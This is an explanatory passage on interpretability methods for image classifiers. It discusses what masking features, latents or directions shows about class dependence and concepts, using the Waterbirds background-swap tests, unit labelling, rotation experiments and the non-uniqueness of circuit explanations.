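Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, give an example in which an intervention's success depends on how its strength is matched. In a Llama model, their reference intervention on a group of latents switched the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. They then recalculated the latents' values and scaled the new intervention to match the reference. It failed on 11 of the 175 inputs when they matched the total size of the change inside the model, but succeeded on all 175 when they matched the change in the output probabilities.

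The choice of latents and test images also made a flip less likely in the aircraft study. Flovik chose the latent that was most active on average for the class. Sharma chose latents that were easy to interpret and covered different parts of an aircraft, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. Masking the most influential one, which responded to areas near the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the true-class score by only 0.237.

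On these images, the average probability of the true class fell by less than 0.001. A small drop δ in the true class's lead over other classes lowers its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The average δ was 0.113, so p must have been about 99% or higher on a typical image, and such confident predictions are hard to flip.

Redundancy is probably the main reason that masking a single latent had little effect. Sharma also blurred the region around each latent's most active patch, which lowered the true-class score by 4.5 and changed 22% of the predictions. Blurring a random region lowered the score by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of the predictions. The active region therefore mattered a great deal even though the latent alone hardly did, so other latents must have carried most of the evidence. Blurring the active region reduced the lead by 4.9 on average. If the effects of latents simply add up, it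 would take more than 40 latents with the average effect to match that reduction.

Two of Flovik's other experiments suggest that how easily a class can be disabled depends on the network. In a ResNet-18 trained on 100 classes, the latents overlapped more between classes, and strong suppression did more damage to non-target classes. Batch size, the number of images in each training step, also mattered. Flovik could disable all ten original classes in networks fine-tuned with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only some of them with batches of 64 to 128.

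Sharma suggests that masking a group of latents may work when masking one does not. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports an example from a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Masking a cluster of latents tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern substantially lowered accuracy for that orientation but had little effect on the others.

Two experiments would largely settle the disagreement. The first subtracts only zₖdₖ for the "church" latent in Flovik's network. If the network still recognises churches, the strength of the original edit explains the difference. If it no longer does, the network concentrates its evidence for churches in one latent.

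The second is to rank the latents in Sharma's network by how much each adds to the score of one aircraft family, then mask the top 1, 5, 20 and 50 together. The experimenter should test these masks on every held-out image, not just those that activate the latents most, and compare the results with those from masking groups of equally active latents. If the network stops recognizing the family after five latents are masked but still recognizes the others, masking one latent at a time was the problem. If it stops only after 50 are masked, and other families are lost too, the evidence for that family is spread over latents that the network also needs to recognize the others.

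## What a masking result says about the network's concepts

If masking a set of features makes a network fail only on killer whales, an experimenter could draw several conclusions. The stronger ones need more evidence.

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output changes under this mask | Predictions for the same inputs with and without the mask |
| The class depends on this set | Little damage to other classes, more damage than comparable sets do, and similar results with other replacement values |
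| The set carries a particular property, such as water | Activity and masking effects on inputs where only that property varies |
| The network has a concept of that property | The set responds to the property in unfamiliar forms, and the network relies on it wherever the property matters |

Masking alone can show only that the class decision depends on the set of masked features. The confusion matrix has a row for each class but none for properties such as fins or water. If every test photograph of a killer whale also shows the sea, masking features for fins and masking features for water could produce the same matrix.

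A feature that only one class decision depends on may not represent that class. In the toy network with buses, trucks and boats, only the bus decision depends on z₂, but z₂ is just as active for trucks. If z₂ represents a property at all, it is one that buses and trucks share, such as having wheels.

Hada and colleagues conclude from their tree masks that small groups of features encode information specific to certain decisions. They do not say what the information is, and they write that "elucidating this remains an open research problem".

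Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a learned concept. The part must be active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Masking can test only the second condition, and only once the experimenter knows which concept the lost predictions involve.

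A concept also has to apply to new cases. In Freiesleben's example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen, but she may have learned it only partly if she fails on negative numbers. Freiesleben also discusses Boge's idea that networks learn "functional concept proxies", which function like concepts in some contexts but lack their relations to other concepts. A 16-class image classifier uses whatever it has learned about killer whales only to choose a label, so it is hard to tell whether it has more than a proxy.

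### Whales or water?

The sparsest tree that Hada and colleagues discuss gives a reason to suspect that some killer-whale features encode water. The tree has one leaf per class, and its branches seem to group classes by their surroundings. One branch holds killer whales, bald eagles, coral reefs, container ships and speedboats. Another holds cars, buses, fire engines and aircraft, and a third holds land animals. Goldfish, which the training photographs show in bowls rather than in the sea, are separate from all of these. Hada and colleagues warn that the network might therefore misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road.

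This is only a hint, because they interpreted the groups after seeing them and other interpretations are possible. For example, the branch with cars and aircraft contains only man-made vehicles, so the tree may have grouped them by shape or material. The masks also came from a different, less sparse tree.

Even if that tree uses water, its two kinds of killer-whale mask may not involve it equally. If the other branch of the node masked for "none to killer whale" leads to another sea class, water can't separate the two classes, and the node's features probably encode something else. The "all to killer whale" mask also covers the nodes nearer the root, including any that separates sea classes from land classes.

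To find out what a set carries, an experimenter needs pictures in which whales and water vary independently. Waterbirds, a standard collection for studying misleading backgrounds, is a good model. As *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes, its makers pasted pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water, which gives four combinations of bird and background. They also supplied the exact outline of each bird. The same could be done for whales:

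1. Cut killer whales out of held-out photographs, and paste each one onto a new photograph of the sea and onto a photograph of grassland.
2. Take the same sea and grassland photographs without a whale, and paste in a patch of similar background, so that every picture has a pasted region.
3. Record the summed activity of the set on all four kinds of picture.
4. Mask the set, and record how far the killer-whale score falls on each.

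The score is more useful than accuracy here. The network probably does not classify an empty sea as a killer whale, so masking can't remove a correct prediction, but it can still lower the score. These are invented results for one set:

| Picture | Activity of the set | Fall in killer-whale score |
|---|---|---|
| Whale on sea | 9 | 6.0 |
| Whale on grass | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sea alone | 7 | 4.5 |
| Grass alone | 1 | 0.0 |

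Adding water raises the masking effect by 4.5 both with a whale (6.0 − 1.5) and without one (4.5 − 0.0). Adding a whale raises it by only 1.5 on either background. The activity shows the same ratio, 6 to 2. This set mostly represents water, although masking it might disable the killer-whale class on ordinary photographs. If activity and effect were high only for whales on the sea, the set would represent the combination of whale and water.

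The set could also be active without affecting the score. For example, water might activate it strongly, while masking the set lowers the score only when a whale is present. The set would then represent water, but the network would use it only alongside other evidence for a whale.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a masking test on the four groups in Waterbirds. The ResNet-50 tested had classified over 97% of the training pictures correctly when bird and background matched, but only 47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land. The researchers zeroed one to three channels, chosen by how sensitive the network's error was to them or by the size of their weights. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the mismatched groups and up to 2.15 points in the matched ones.

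If the masked channels simply carried the background, masking them should have improved accuracy on landbirds on water, because the water leads the network to misclassify them as waterbirds. Instead, training accuracy on the mismatched groups fell in nearly all the experiments, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. You and colleagues conclude that a few channels help the network memorise unusual training pictures.

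Alternatively, the network's classifications of the mismatched pictures may be easier to change. The network already misclassified many of these pictures, so more of the rest were probably close to the decision boundary. The researchers also gave the same channels random weights and added noise to them, but masking other, randomly chosen channels would be a better check.

### Why a feature's position does not settle the question

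Each of Hada and colleagues' features belongs to one position in the picture, so it might seem enough to check whether the masked features lie over the whale or over the water. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a reason to doubt this. They ran a network on a picture of a bird and on a version with a different background. They then replaced the features at the background's positions with their values from the other version, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the background's effect this removed:

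W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score with the other background).

If the score is 8 for the original picture and 5 with the other background, a replacement that lowers the score to 5.5 gives W = 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and one that lowers it only to 7.7 gives W = 0.3/3 = 0.1.

The tests used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on a similar set of car pictures that also varied an object beside the car. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to a low level and stayed there, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the difference between the two runs had usually started spreading to other positions. A late feature positioned over a whale, like those in the VGG-16 tree masks, may therefore carry information about the water around it.

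Wang and Lu's method also suggests a more direct test for the killer-whale set. The experimenter runs the network on an image of a whale at sea, but replaces the set's values with those from an image of the same whale on grass. If the killer-whale score falls about as much as it does when the whole background changes, the set carries most of the background's influence on the decision. Zeroing the set can't show this, because it also removes any other information the features carry.

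Water is also only a guess, because photographs of killer whales may share other properties, such as grey light or spray, that nobody thought to vary. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, propose using automated concept discovery to find candidate shortcuts in a trained vision model, which could provide a list of properties to test.

### Naming units before removing them

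Bau and colleagues had separate evidence about what their units responded to. For each unit, they marked the 1% of positions, across all the images, where it was most active. Another network, trained to outline things in pictures, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They measured the match by intersection over union:

IoU = share of positions with both / share of positions with at least one.

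Each unit was named after the concept it matched best. The four units whose removal most impaired the network's recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These concepts make sense for a ski resort, which makes the twenty-unit experiment described earlier more informative.

The matches were often loose. A unit named "airplane" had an IoU of only 9.0%. Part of the reason may be that airplanes are rare. The unit's active region always covers 1% of positions, so a concept that covers 0.1% can't score above 10%, even if the unit is active everywhere the concept appears. In that case, 90% of the unit's active region would still lie on something else.

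Bau and colleagues also tested the airplane unit on ImageNet, although the network had been trained only to recognise scenes, never with "airplane" as a label. A threshold on the unit's peak activity separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that the unit responds to something typical of airplane pictures in general. But many such pictures also show open sky, so the unit has the same problem as the killer-whale set.

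The concepts a unit matches can also help predict which class its removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues tried making this prediction from each unit's match with 1,198 concepts, as well as from its selectivity. On two held-out copies of AlexNet, the concept-based predictions were right 38.67% of the time. The relationship between what a unit responds to and which class depends on it therefore carried over to networks that had learned their units from scratch.

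However, concept scores were hardly better than measures that use no concepts. Class selectivity reached 38.08%, and the correlation between a unit's activity and the predicted probability of each class reached 38.28%. The layer has 256 units, so concepts gave 198 correct predictions out of 512, selectivity gave 195 and correlation gave 196.

Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes matched human concepts best, while units important to only one class, or to none, matched them less well. This makes the results of a masking test harder to name, because the test is used to find features that matter to a single class. The pattern is to be expected, since a concept such as snow is useful for recognising glaciers as well as ski resorts.

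If the killer-whale set represented water in general, masking it should also harm some other sea classes. Hada and colleagues report that their "none to class k" masks mostly did not affect other classes. This is some evidence against a general water feature, unless the network can use other features in its place to recognize ships and coral reefs.

### Features with several meanings

Some features, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. The ResNet-50 channel mentioned earlier, for example, was active for both snow and dog-like animals. If masking such a channel made the network worse at recognising ski resorts, an experimenter who looked only at pictures of ski resorts would call it a snow feature. If the network also got worse at recognising a dog breed, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it uses snow to recognise that breed.

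Suppose that w is the amount of water in a picture, f is the amount of fin, and two features compute

z₁ = 2w + f; z₂ = w + 2f.

Each feature responds to both properties, so zeroing either feature removes some evidence for both. Yet the two properties can still be separated exactly, because w = (2z₁ − z₂)/3 and f = (2z₂ − z₁)/3. With one unit of each property, the features are (3, 3). To remove only the water, the experimenter subtracts (2, 1), which leaves (1, 2). A direction, meaning a fixed combination of features, is therefore the right thing to mask here. Masking z₁ and z₂ together would remove the fin as well.

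*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number computed from the input, including a neuron, a channel, a direction or a sparse autoencoder latent. The Gemma results showed that masking latents can affect tasks about as selectively as masking neurons, but showing what a latent means still requires separate evidence.

### What rotating the features shows

If most properties lay along arbitrary directions, single features would be no better to mask than random mixtures of them. Zhou and colleagues tested this as follows:

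1. Multiply the layer's features by a random rotation matrix Q, which turns each new coordinate into a mixture of all the units.
2. Set one of the new coordinates to zero.
3. Rotate back, and run the rest of the network.

The masked features are Qᵀ(m ⊙ Qz), where z is the original feature vector, Q is a rotation, and m is 0 for the chosen coordinate and 1 for the others. If m is all ones, the two rotations cancel and the network's output is unchanged. In the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a random direction hurt its worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did. The two kinds of removal differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy.

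Hada and colleagues rotated the 8,192 features of VGG-16 with a fixed matrix and trained their sparse trees on the result.

| Features | λ | Features used by the tree | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,366 | 7.91% |
| Rotated | 1 | 8,192 | 7.91% |
| Original | 33 | 408 | 9.56% |
| Rotated | 45 | 335 | 11.34% |

The rotation loses no information, so a tree that can use every feature does equally well. But the rotated tree stayed dense over a wide range of penalties, and once it became sparse, it made about 57 more mistakes on the 3,200 test images than the sparse tree on the original features. It also used 73 fewer features, which may account for part of the difference.

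Both experiments support the view that class information is more concentrated in the features a network learns than in mixtures of them. Hada and colleagues attribute this to training and not to the design of VGG-16, because the network could have learned mixed features. The design probably contributes too. The layer replaces each feature's negative values with zero, so it could not output the rotated version of its features, which generally contains negative values.

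Neither experiment shows that each feature is a concept. A random direction in a layer of 256 units mixes all of them, so it is easy to outperform. In the example with water and fins, z₁ responds to only two properties and would do much better than a mixture of hundreds, but it has no single meaning. The tree experiment also measured only how well sparse trees classify, without masking the rotated features in the network.

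### More than one set can pass

In the toy network, z₁ and z₂ each pass the test for "bus". If one experimenter stopped after finding z₁, which only buses activate, and another stopped after finding z₂, they would give different accounts of how the network recognises a bus.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts that gave perfect answers. They also tried labelling the neurons in each part with logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 labellings per part that fitted the neurons' activity.

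The median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked.

These counts exaggerate how different the explanations are, because two parts that differ by a single connection count separately. They also come from tests of sufficiency, whereas a strong necessity result narrows the possible explanations. If masking a set disables a class while every other feature keeps its value, the other features can't support the decision on their own, at least for that replacement value. Any sufficient set must then include at least one of the masked features, provided that adding features to a sufficient set never makes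 it insufficient. Several sets can still be necessary, as z₁ and z₂ are.

Larger networks also allow more than one choice of which units to mask. Li and Subramani estimated neuron importance in two ways, which selected mostly different neurons with similarly specific effects. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that another tree might lead to different masks for the same network. Zhou and colleagues' predictions across retrained copies of a network suggest that the link between properties and classes is partly stable even when the individual units are not.

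Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a network. A non-unique explanation is enough to support the claim that a class depends on a set, because "bus depends on z₁" and "bus depends on z₂" are both true, but not the claim that the network recognises buses by one particular property. They also doubt that choosing the smallest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an alternative. In this case, z₁ and z₂ are the same size, so that rule could not choose between them anyway.

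### Is it a class detector?

Suppose that masking a set of units reliably stops the network from recognizing killer whales in held-out pictures, does far more damage than matched random and activity-matched masks, and spares the other classes. There is then a case for calling the set a killer-whale detector, because that name describes what the network loses without it. The set may do this job even if nobody can say which properties it uses. The case is stronger if the decision also survives when the experimenter keeps only this set, as the ski-resort decision mostly did with twenty units.

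The objection is that a masking test measures neither hits nor false alarms, which are how people judge a detector. A smoke detector, for example, should sound when there is smoke and stay silent when there is none. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) applied this standard to units in AlexNet, and to units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors. Even the most selective units in AlexNet missed many members of their class, responded to many other objects, or both. The study concludes that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

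For example, suppose the airplane unit's threshold is set so that it is wrong equally often for airplanes and for other objects, 14.4% of the time. Among 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, the unit would respond to about 144 pictures of other things and to at most two airplanes.

A group of features may detect a class better than a single unit does, and this is easy to check. Hada and colleagues already add up the features in each class's set to get a score, which they use to find the most important parts of a photograph. An experimenter could set a threshold on that score using one group of pictures, then count hits and false alarms on another group that includes killer whales on grass and seas without whales. If the set responds to the whales but not to the water, it would be reasonable to call it a killer-whale detector. Without that evidence, it is more accurate to call it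 a set of features that the killer-whale decision depends on.
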